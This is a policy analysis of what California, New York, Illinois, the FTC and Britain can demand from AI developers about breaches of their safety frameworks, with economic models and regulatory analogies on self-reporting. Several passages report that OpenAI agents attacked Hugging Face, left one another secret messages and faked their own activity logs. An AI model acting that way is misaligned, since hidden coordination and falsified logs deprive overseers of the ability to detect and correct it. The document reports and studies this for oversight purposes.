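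Martino Lena considers access necessary but not enough, because an official can watch a company make a decision without learning the judgements behind it. That is a fair objection to relying on the team to decide whether a model is safe. It matters less for deviations, because an official with the framework and the raw log could check many promises by comparing dates. Companies would also find a right to read the log much easier to accept than a power to stop their models.

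## What American and British authorities receive and can demand

In the EU, developers that signed the Code must write an account of their deviations every year. California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, doesn't require one. Its SB 53 requires developers to send the state two kinds of routine filing, but a developer can break its safety framework without having to mention it in either. The state's Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission can demand a company's internal records, but only if they have a reason to investigate. Britain has no law on frontier AI safety, so its government mostly depends on what companies choose to share.

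### What California receives

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a portal for both filings. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, developers use it to submit critical safety incident reports and periodic summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Under the text of the Act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report as it learns more, but it doesn't have to.

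The summaries of internal risk are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells Cal OES. They cover how dangerous the models are, not whether the developer kept its promises. The duty applies only to "any assessment" the developer makes, so a developer that made none in a quarter would arguably have nothing to send.

Neither filing would have had to include Anthropic's four shortfalls of 2024. The missing biological classifiers are a less clear case, because that gap lasted until April 2026, after SB 53 took effect in January. Nobody appears to have been hurt, so the gap was not a critical safety incident. A summary of internal risk could have mentioned it, but only if Anthropic had already noticed the gap and the assessment behind the summary covered it.

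A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A large developer's report must summarize its risk assessments and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A company that falsely wrote that it had finished every evaluation could face a penalty. But a list of the steps a company took wouldn't normally mention the ones it skipped, and an omission is harder to prove misleading than a false statement.

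SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-risk summaries and covered employees' reports from California's public records law, so journalists can't use that law to get them. State officials may pass incident reports and employees' reports to legislators, the governor, the federal government and other agencies. The clause that allows this doesn't mention the internal-risk summaries.

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, and the Attorney General must send them a similar one about reports from employees. If these annual reports contain only counts, legislators won't be able to tell a serious warning from a misunderstanding.

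### What employees can tell the Attorney General

If a deviation harms nobody, the state will probably learn of it only from an employee. Covered employees can report a breach of the company's framework or a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General without first using the company's anonymous channel. Other employees can report violations too. SB 53 protects people who disclose "information" and doesn't mention copying documents, so an employee who wants to send raw log entries should probably talk to a lawyer first.

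Outside evaluators have less protection. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, point out that legislators removed them from the bill at the last minute. A nondisclosure agreement can therefore stop an evaluator from taking a concern to a regulator, or even to the developer's board. This matters because an evaluator may be the only outsider who knows that a test ran late or that the company ignored the result.

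Employees also have to believe that the state will understand them. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of staff at frontier developers in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch founded the organisation that ran the survey, and the article doesn't give the number of respondents. Still, the result is plausible because the state had almost no AI specialists. The Attorney General's office has since announced that it is hiring one.

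### The Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026 about the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had compared the breach with each kind of critical safety incident a few weeks earlier.

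| What a developer must report | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear |

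The last category has three conditions. Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, as the first requires, because nobody had said publicly whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The second requires the behaviour to occur outside a test designed to elicit it. They thought the breach arguably met this condition, since OpenAI had meant to measure hacking skills inside a closed environment. The third looked hardest to meet, because limited damage to one company falls far short of mass casualties.

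Better evidence of deception came out in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. They found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. It is now hard to argue that there was no deception, but Snow had given the state's view more than two weeks earlier. The breach may still not meet the third condition. Even so, the timing shows a flaw in the rule, which makes a developer decide whether an incident qualifies before anyone has investigated it properly. Arnold and Llerena argue that incident reports should produce this kind of information rather than depend on it.

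The threshold also has the odd result that a developer wouldn't have to tell the state if thieves stole a model's weights and nobody was injured, however much the weights had cost to train. The employee responsible for preventing the theft could still be a covered employee, because the whistleblower rules use a broader definition.

A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. An emergency agency has little use for reports of every software bug at OpenAI, but an attack by hundreds of AI agents on another company is hardly routine. OpenAI seems to agree that the law is too narrow, judging by The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

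OpenAI could have broken its own framework in the weeks before the breach, for example when it resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and still have had nothing to report. The outside investigation doesn't settle whether it did. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood examined only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded.

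### The Midas Project's allegations

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that the allegations rest on OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and give the model a tier from one to three for each risk. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

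OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had published evaluations of these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

This defence is reasonable for cyberattacks, because OpenAI had publicly given Astra the highest rating in the older framework. It is much weaker for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk, so OpenAI can't easily point to an equivalent.

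Anyone can see from the framework and the published reports that the tiers are missing, but an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers and kept them private, assigned them late, or never assigned them. SB 53 seems to create a problem for the company either way. If OpenAI did the assessments, it should have summarised them in its transparency reports, and if it didn't, it broke its own framework. The company's best answer is probably that the older tests were the required assessments under another name. An internal document matching the old ratings to the new tiers would support this if it was dated before the releases, but would be far less convincing if it was written after the Midas Project's analysis.

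Internal records would also help to show whether OpenAI's reply was lawful. SB 53 bans misleading statements about compliance unless the company makes them in good faith and they are reasonable in the circumstances. Good faith would be easier to believe if nobody at OpenAI had noticed the missing tiers than if a compliance officer had warned about them in June.

The Attorney General doesn't appear to have taken any public action on the allegations. If he sued and proved three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

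*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The case fits that prediction, since a nonprofit found the problem by reading public documents. That method can't detect broken promises that leave no public trace, such as a skipped internal approval.

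*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, gives a more hopeful account. It describes SB 53 as trusting developers to design their own practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The first part is right, but the second is generous, since the Act doesn't empower Cal OES to inspect a developer or demand its files. The report does acknowledge that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and more information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, one of its several contributors, now works at Cal OES.

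### What the Attorney General can demand

The California Attorney General's power to get records comes mostly from laws older than SB 53. Under the state's Government Code, he can subpoena documents and testimony while investigating a suspected violation, before filing a lawsuit. Only he can sue for SB 53's civil penalties.

Rob Bonta, who holds the office now, is investigating OpenAI's role in the attack on Hugging Face. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report, quotes him saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He can also raise the matter at his quarterly meetings with OpenAI's managers.

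A subpoena could reach records that SB 53's routine filings leave out. Bonta could ask for the June 27 advice that stopping the evaluation wasn't necessary, the emails in which executives asked for faster testing, and any log of deviations, including later edits. OpenAI could withhold legally privileged pages and ask a court to narrow the demand, but it couldn't decide on its own to provide a summary instead of the originals.

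But Bonta can get only records that still exist. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years anything they redact from their published documents, but it has no similar rule for noncompliance records. A company that routinely deletes old messages may lose the evidence before it has any reason to expect an investigation.

Mission Local reports that members of Congress have demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". Individual members can write letters, but they need a committee or the full chamber to issue a subpoena.

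### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois now have laws similar to California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls this the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls the states laboratories that are trying out different approaches, but Arnold and Llerena found that all three define a critical safety incident identically, so the Hugging Face breach would raise the same doubts in each.

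New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 included two duties that California's SB 53 does not. Developers would have had to keep records of their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to show the Attorney General their safety protocols on request, with very few redactions. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, notes that Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the bill closer to SB 53 before she signed it in December. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* also concludes that the final law closely follows California's.

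The New York and California laws still differ. When Hochul signed New York's Act, her office said that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred, compared with 15 days from discovery in California. The shorter deadline won't help with deviations that aren't incidents. Penalties under the Act can reach $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will assess the largest developers and publish annual reports. This office could matter most for noncompliance records, since financial regulators are used to asking companies whether they follow their own policies.

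The Illinois law is SB 315. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict what officials can do with companies' assessments of internal use. They warn that this information is much less useful "if locked away in a state agency in Illinois", and want states to be able to share it with people who can act on it, including the federal government. Their argument also applies to deviations. An Illinois official who read that a developer had switched off a safeguard might have no colleague who could judge how dangerous that was, while a federal specialist could.

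### Proposals to investigate more incidents

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends widening these laws considerably. The rules would cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious incidents. Developers would also have to preserve specified data, make agents' actions easier to trace, and write plans to fix their failures. Officials would follow up on those plans. The brief also proposes trying out legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.

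The rule on near misses would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, and it might have covered the months without biological classifiers. It still wouldn't cover a late test or an approval a manager skipped, unless something dangerous nearly followed. The independent investigations matter more for those cases, because an investigator who asks how an incident happened will often find earlier deviations, including ones that seemed harmless at the time. If the law set the scope of the investigation under GovAI's plan, the company couldn't exclude those questions the way OpenAI did with METR and Redwood.

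The rule on preserving data would also help every other reader, including auditors, directors and prosecutors, who may disagree about which records matter but can only read logs that have been kept.

Arnold and Llerena similarly want agencies to have the power to investigate and to adjust the reporting rules as they learn. They accept that companies need time to contain an incident, so they suggest a short notice first and the details later. They also list questions that a short report would leave open, such as whether the developer had seen similar incidents before, how long it took to notice the breach and how quickly it warned the victims. The answers would depend heavily on noncompliance records and other internal files.

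### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate a company that misleads the public about following a safety framework, though it doesn't enforce the frameworks themselves. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry it had begun that summer. CBS News (October 2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

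Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could impose significant costs and change how it designs its models. The FTC doesn't appear to have announced any findings.

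The agency is using its long-standing authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Suppose a developer advertises that every model passes its biological safety tests before release, but its log shows that it skipped them for one model. The log would be evidence that the statement was false, and the dates on the entries might show that managers knew. A three-day delay in an evaluation would make a weak case, since few customers would have chosen differently.

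The FTC can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. A company can ask the commission to narrow a demand, but if it still refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to court to enforce the demand. Testimony is a useful addition to a log because an investigator can ask a witness under oath who lowered a severity rating and why. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It more often obtains an order that governs the company's future conduct, with fines if the company breaks it. Such an order can require outside assessments for years, which would give the FTC regular information about compliance that it lacks today.

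### Britain's voluntary system

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has some of the best model testers in any government, but it isn't a regulator. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 18, 2026) notes that AISI relies on voluntary cooperation. A developer doesn't have to give it a new model before release, tell it about an incident, or act if AISI disagrees with the developer about safety. Even a developer that gives AISI a model might not give it any records of noncompliance.

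On September 4 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face breach and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). *Guardrails for growth* lists ten gaps in the British system, including no mandatory incident reporting, no statutory powers to get access to models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, and no powers to restrict or halt a release. The committee also found that whistleblowers have too little protection.

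It makes recommendations on each gap and suggests that the country may need a combination of five kinds of measures, including targeted legislation and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It also recommends that the government explain how existing and new laws would fit together.

Independent verification is the most relevant of these to noncompliance records. A verifier who checks only whether a model is dangerous could do so without reading those records. But a company's statement that it follows its framework is also a safety claim, and verifying it requires the company's approvals, test dates and logs. If Parliament legislates, it would help for the law to say explicitly that verifiers may see these records.

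British authorities have some powers to compel documents for other purposes. The Information Commissioner, for example, can demand information from a company that may have mishandled personal data. Commons committees can send for papers and witnesses, but their means of enforcement are weak. UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a session on October 13 at which former OpenAI and Anthropic employees discussed the safety concerns that led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered questions about that testimony. MPs could compare the two accounts, but without internal records they had little way to tell which was right.

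A new law would also have to reach companies abroad. The committee notes that most of the leading models are developed by firms based in the United States and China, which are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, as the EU does for its own market, and it has more direct influence over Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The government normally replies to a committee's report within two months, so its answer is due in January 2027.

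## Whether outside access makes companies record less

Companies might keep fewer noncompliance records if lawmakers give outsiders the right to read them. This objection to wider access is serious and has a sound basis in economics. But the danger comes mainly from punishing companies for what they write down while rarely catching those that write nothing. Regulators in other industries have dealt with this problem in several ways, though AI regulators can't easily copy all of them.

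### Why a company might not look

During an environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed this, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) write in *Environmental Self-Auditing* that the state would never have known about the emissions if Coors hadn't investigated. A rival brewer who read about the case might reasonably have decided not to investigate its own emissions.

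Arlen had already identified the general problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Under the traditional American rule, a company is liable for the crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it tried to stop them. Monitoring employees deters some crimes but makes the authorities more likely to catch the company for the rest.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives an example in which monitoring staff prevents violations but leaves the company worse off. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities detect one violation in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the authorities detect half of the violations, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines. A larger fine doesn't fix this, because the extra half fine grows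 with it.

Pfaff and Sanchirico apply similar reasoning to companies that don't know whether they are complying. They also point out that a company that hasn't investigated is less likely to be caught, so it weighs the cost of looking and fixing against a fairly small expected fine. It may therefore decide not to look even when the search would uncover a problem well worth fixing.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, reach a more encouraging conclusion about offenders who turn themselves in. The authorities save money because they don't have to find these offenders, who in turn exchange an uncertain penalty for a certain one. Someone with a 5% chance of a $400,000 fine should be willing to confess if the fine for confessing is below $20,000.

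But as Pfaff and Sanchirico note, the offenders in Kaplow and Shavell's model already know what they did. An AI developer often doesn't know that it has failed to comply. Anthropic couldn't have reported in February 2026 that its biological classifiers were off on the contractor platforms, because it didn't find out until April. A lower penalty for self-reporting would have helped only if it had made the company search harder for such failures.

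### Illustration: whether to record one deviation

Suppose an engineer at the imaginary developer notices that a safety check has not run for a week, and the company has to decide whether to record the problem. Let b be the benefit of fixing it and c the cost of recording and investigating it. If an outsider reads the record, the company faces a penalty f. If the company records nothing, outsiders still discover the problem with probability q, and the penalty is then F. Both penalties include lawsuits, delays and bad publicity as well as fines.

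The company records the deviation if:

b − c − f > −qF

The left side is what the company gains or loses by recording, and the right side is what it expects to lose by keeping quiet. Suppose b is 50, c is 10, f is 100 and F is 400, all in thousands of dollars, and q is 5%. Recording then costs the company a net $60,000, while keeping quiet has an expected cost of $20,000. The company therefore keeps quiet, even though the repair is worth five times what the record costs and the penalty for getting caught is four times the penalty for an honest record.

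| What changes | Result of recording | Expected result of silence | Does the company record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −60 | −20 | No |
| No outsider can read the record, so f is 0 | 40 | −20 | Yes |
| f falls to 40 | 0 | −20 | Yes |
| q rises to 20% | −60 | −80 | Yes |
| Both penalties double | −160 | −40 | No |

With the other numbers fixed, the company records if f is below 60 or if q is above 15%. Doubling both penalties makes not recording even more attractive, so legislators who double every fine after a scandal could lead companies to record less.

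The table also shows that the effect depends on what else the outsider can see. A regulator who reads only the log raises f but has little effect on q. One who also compares deployment dates with test dates, or hears from employees, raises q as well, which gives the company a reason to record.

A company may also be more willing to record minor deviations than serious ones. Suppose a test is a day late, with b at 20, c at 10, f at 5 and F at 20. The company gains 5 by recording the delay and loses 1 by staying silent, so it records the delay. Its log could therefore list many late tests but omit the missing safety check, and a reader might take the number of entries as a sign of candour.

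However, the company may be able to fix the problem without recording it. An engineer could restart the safety check that afternoon and tell nobody outside the team. At a 5% chance of discovery, this quiet repair is worth 50 − 20, or 30, which is more than recording is worth even when f is only 40. Raising q to 20% isn't enough by itself either, because the quiet repair then leaves the company 30 worse off and recording leaves it 60 worse off. If the regulator both lowers f to 40 and raises q to 20%, recording leaves the company no worse off and the quiet repair leaves it 30 worse off, so the company opens a record.

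In a real company, several people with different incentives affect what gets recorded. The engineer who writes the entry won't pay the fine, and a manager who tells the engineer to delete it creates a potential whistleblower. This probably makes the problem less severe than one would expect from the numbers, but a company can also lose records because one manager is nervous, even if nobody chose that as a policy.

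### Rewarding companies that look

Arlen and Kraakman's main remedy is to base the penalty partly on whether the company met its duty to monitor, investigate and report. In their example, if companies that met this duty paid no fine, monitoring would no longer increase what a company expected to pay. But they argue that reducing the penalty is often better than removing it, because a company that pays nothing has less reason to prevent violations.

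This requires a court or regulator to know what adequate monitoring looks like. Pfaff and Sanchirico add that a regulator usually can't see how hard a company looked, and they suggest signs the regulator could use instead.

One sign is how the regulator found the violation. Suppose it catches 30% of violations at companies that investigated and 15% at companies that didn't. At companies that investigated, a revealing document helps in 70% of the cases caught, compared with 20% at the others. If the fine is one and a third times the harm when there is such a document and eight times the harm when there isn't, the expected fine equals the harm whether or not the company investigated. (Pfaff and Sanchirico give the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but their sums work only with one and a third.)

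A regulator can reasonably go easier on an AI developer that recorded its own offence, because a developer whose log shows a skipped test has at least looked for problems and kept the evidence. A much larger penalty makes sense if the regulator learns about the same test from an employee and finds nothing in the log.

A regulator could also reduce penalties for companies that disclose what they find. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that companies might confess to moderate violations to draw attention away from worse ones. The regulator would still need staff to catch the companies that didn't confess, so it might save less money than Kaplow and Shavell's argument suggests.

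Their last proposal is "inverse negligence", an extra penalty for a problem that the company didn't find but would have fixed if it had. Criminal law usually punishes a company more for knowing about a problem and doing nothing, which is fair but also rewards ignorance. Under inverse negligence, Anthropic could have faced a higher penalty for the missing classifiers because counting classifier checks would have revealed the gap months earlier.

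American experience suggests that small reductions in fines achieve little. In 1991 federal sentencing guidelines introduced lower fines for companies that had effective compliance programmes, reported their crimes or cooperated with prosecutors. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argues that the reductions were too small to make up for the greater chance of punishment that came with these steps, especially at large companies whose managers were involved. Consistent with this, crimes at listed companies lasted about as long after the guidelines as before. From 1999 the Justice Department offered much more by encouraging prosecutors not to charge companies that policed themselves well. GovAI's proposal to protect AI developers that report early and candidly would probably need to be similarly generous.

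### What happened when the EPA cut its fines

In 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its own discount on fines for companies that report their violations. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through systematic checks, promptly reports it and corrects it, normally within 60 days, does not pay the part of the fine that reflects the violation's seriousness. A company that finds the violation another way can get 75% off that part. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities used it from 1997 to 2003.

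Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008) examined what happened at facilities after they disclosed a violation. It compared 688 of these facilities with others in the same industries that had disclosed nothing but had identical recent records of inspections, violations and enforcement. It followed all 19,986 facilities in the sample from two years before the disclosure to five years after.

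Accidental and other abnormal releases of toxic chemicals fell by 20% at the facilities that disclosed, relative to the others, and inspections fell by 17%. Among those that disclosed, releases fell by 23% at facilities with clean recent records. Those with recent violations showed no statistically significant improvement, and inspectors didn't visit them any less.

This is encouraging, but only indirect evidence about whether penalties discourage companies from keeping records. The managers who disclosed violations may already have been planning to improve. The facilities also reported their own releases, so part of the fall could reflect less reporting, especially since inspectors were visiting less often.

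*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* studies the decision to disclose by comparing all 551 companies that used the Audit Policy from October 1998 to September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that the authorities had caught breaking environmental law. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement led more companies to disclose. This counts against the argument that raising q encourages recording, though Toffel and Short cite two other studies, one of them their own, that did find a link. The differences in enforcement between companies may also have been too small to affect their decisions.

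The companies mostly used the policy for failures to report to the authorities, not for illegal emissions or permit breaches. We would expect this from the worked example, since companies have less to lose by admitting minor violations. But the policy's exclusions probably account for some of the pattern.

Many states went further than the EPA. By 2000, twenty-one had given companies some legal protection for what they found in their own environmental audits, and some also granted immunity from penalties. In data on state industries from 1989 to 2003, keeping audits out of court and granting limited immunity were associated with less pollution and fewer inspections, while sweeping immunity was associated with more of both. This was probably because companies that expected no penalty had less reason to prevent violations. An AI law that excused every recorded deviation could have the same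 effect.

### Medical devices: opening the audit reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long read manufacturers' records of deviations, complaints and corrective actions. But for decades its inspectors did not routinely ask for companies' internal audit reports on their quality systems. For medical devices, the exemption also covered management review minutes and supplier audits, according to The FDA Group, a consultancy.

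The FDA wanted companies to criticise themselves frankly without fear of an immediate citation, according to Global Key Solutions' *QMSR Changes and What to Expect*. Investigators could still find the underlying problems, because a company that received complaints about a faulty pump, for example, had to keep a complaint file and show it to them.

A new device rule, the Quality Management System Regulation, ended the exemption on February 2, 2026. FDA Law Blog's *Understanding FDA’s Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* (2026) explains that companies must now make all three kinds of record available. Ropes & Gray's *A QMSR State of Mind* (2026) notes that the day after the rule took effect, the FDA's website still listed the old policy against reading audit results as current. That policy also covers drug makers, whose audits the device rule doesn't affect.

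The new rule follows an international standard, ISO 13485, and many manufacturers were already showing these reports to certifiers and foreign regulators. The rule also lets inspectors see whether managers acted on bad news. Suppose a company's auditor warned about the faulty pump in March and managers opened a corrective action in September. Under the old rule, an inspector might have seen only the September file and thought the company had acted at once.

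The counterargument is that auditors may now write blander reports and deliver the worst news in person. A manager who wants an honest opinion of a factory might also prefer not to have it in writing if an inspector could read it the next week.

It is too early to tell which effect is stronger. RAPS's *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* covers results from February to mid-April, when the most common problems were in risk management, followed by outsourcing and complaint handling. These results don't measure whether auditors had become less candid. Measuring that would require comparing audit reports from before and after the change, and many companies audit each part of their business only once a year.

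The old exemption is still a useful precedent because the agency left audit reports alone to protect candour but still insisted on reading deviation records. At an AI developer, the closest equivalents to deviation records are the raw log and the investigation files. A framework assessment under the EU Code is more like an internal audit report, so the fear of losing candour is a better argument for restricting access to the assessment than to the log.

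The end of the exemption also makes any promise of confidentiality from an AI regulator less credible. A company that writes candidly because current rules protect its reports has to consider that a later rule could remove that protection.

### Nuclear plants and airlines

Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) read the individual entries in plants' corrective action systems, and plants still write thousands of entries a year. In the worked example's terms, the NRC keeps f low and q high. If a plant commits a minor violation and enters it in its system, the NRC normally documents it without a formal citation or a fine. NRC rules also require plants to identify and correct significant problems, and inspectors who work at the plant every day have a good chance of noticing a problem that isn't in the system.

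An AI regulator could fairly easily treat departments that report few problems with suspicion, as the NRC does, but employing full-time inspectors like the NRC's would be much harder.

Aviation relies more on limiting punishment and disclosure. A pilot can report a mistake to a system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally imposes no fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover crimes or aircraft accidents. At many airlines, staff from the airline, the union and the FAA also review individual employee reports together.

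Airlines also analyse data from flight recorders to spot problems such as unstable landings. Under approved programmes, the FAA receives aggregated data and can't use the programme's data to punish an airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Federal law also restricts the release of safety information that airlines share voluntarily, so they have less reason to fear that what they tell the regulator will become public.

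These protections plausibly work, but the evidence is weaker than their reputation suggests. Toffel and Short cite a 2004 finding by congressional auditors that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme to evaluate their reporting system, which began in 1975. The airlines' good safety record doesn't show that the protections work, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same years.

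Flight recorders avoid one part of the problem, since a pilot can't leave a hard landing out of the data. An AI developer's systems can also record when an evaluation ran or how many conversations a classifier checked, without anyone deciding whether to report it. But the company still decides what its systems record and how long it keeps the data.

### Putting a lawyer in charge

A company that worries about outsiders reading its records can still investigate deviations by having its lawyers run the investigations and then claiming legal privilege over the results.

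American attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn* (1981), the Supreme Court held that this can include what employees tell the company's lawyers during an internal investigation. Unlike the privilege in EU competition law, the American privilege covers communications with a company's own staff lawyers. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so an engineer who has told a lawyer when a test finished can't refuse on that ground to tell others. The separate work-product doctrine protects documents that a company prepares because it expects litigation.

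An investigation can be privileged even if the company had to carry it out. In *Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered an investigation under a compliance programme that defence regulations required. It held that the privilege applies if obtaining legal advice was one of the investigation's significant purposes. An AI developer could make the same argument about an investigation that its safety framework requires.

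A company would not always succeed in withholding a record by arguing that it was prepared for a lawsuit. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons even without the lawsuits. Anthropic promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy to investigate every report of noncompliance, so it would struggle to argue that it wrote up a late evaluation only because it expected someone to sue.

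A company can also lose the privilege by voluntarily giving a privileged report to one authority. Most federal appeals courts will then treat it as having given up the privilege against everybody else. In 2012, the appeals court that covers California rejected "selective waiver", the idea that a company can share a document with the government and keep the privilege against others, even though the company had a confidentiality agreement with the government. One appeals court accepted the idea in 1978, but few have followed it.

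Suppose OpenAI's lawyers wrote a frank report on the Hugging Face breach, and the company gave it to the Federal Trade Commission to show good faith. Shareholders suing over the breach could then demand the same report. Federal evidence rules would usually protect the company's other privileged documents on the subject, but the report might be all the shareholders needed. A careful lawyer would therefore advise the company to withhold the report, or to brief the officials orally, which would leave them with nothing to check later.

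Congress solved this problem for banks in 2006 with a law that lets them give privileged documents to federal, state or foreign bank supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. The supervisors can read the candid version, and a customer who sues a bank is no worse off than if the bank had never shared it.

AI developers have no equivalent of the bank exception, and California couldn't fully provide one, because federal courts apply their own privilege rules to federal claims. A similar federal law for AI developers would remove one good reason for refusing to share an investigation file. It should cover only documents that are already privileged. Otherwise, a company could send its raw log to a regulator and then argue that nobody else was allowed to see it.

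Directors can normally read privileged documents without affecting the privilege because they act for the company. Showing a lawyer's advice to outside auditors often waives attorney-client privilege, but work-product protection usually survives because the auditor isn't the company's opponent in court. The effect of showing privileged documents to Anthropic's trustees is harder to predict because the Long-Term Benefit Trust is legally separate from the company.

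Companies can avoid many of these disputes by keeping the facts separate from the legal advice. If a company records in its ordinary log that the classifier went offline on January 6, that an employee reported it on January 14 and that engineers repaired it in March, a regulator can read those facts without seeing a lawyer's opinion on whether the company broke the law. Putting the dates only in the lawyer's memo makes them much harder for everyone else to find, including the company's own engineers.

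### Why AI developers are a harder case

Toffel and Short compared nearly 20,000 facilities, but only six companies signed the White House accord. If one of them recorded half as many deviations after a regulator gained access, nobody could tell from the numbers whether it had become safer or more secretive. It would also be hard to publish anonymous statistics about six companies without revealing which one had a bad quarter.

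With only six companies, a regulator could get to know each one's records well, which the EPA could never do with thousands of factories. But all six would immediately hear how it treated the first company to hand over an honest log. If the regulator responded by fining that company for a three-day delay, the other five would probably record less, as the rival brewers may have done after Coors.

The vagueness of AI frameworks causes a different problem. An airline pilot usually knows when the plane has left its assigned altitude, but an AI developer can often interpret an ambiguous rule in its own favor and log nothing, and it can also rewrite the rule.

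The economic models mostly leave this out because they assume that somebody else has set the rules. Wider access might lead AI developers to write weaker frameworks as well as keep shorter logs, and neither a lower f nor a higher q would fully prevent that. Vague rules also make Arlen and Kraakman's remedy harder to apply, since no regulator has yet defined how thoroughly a developer should search for its own deviations.

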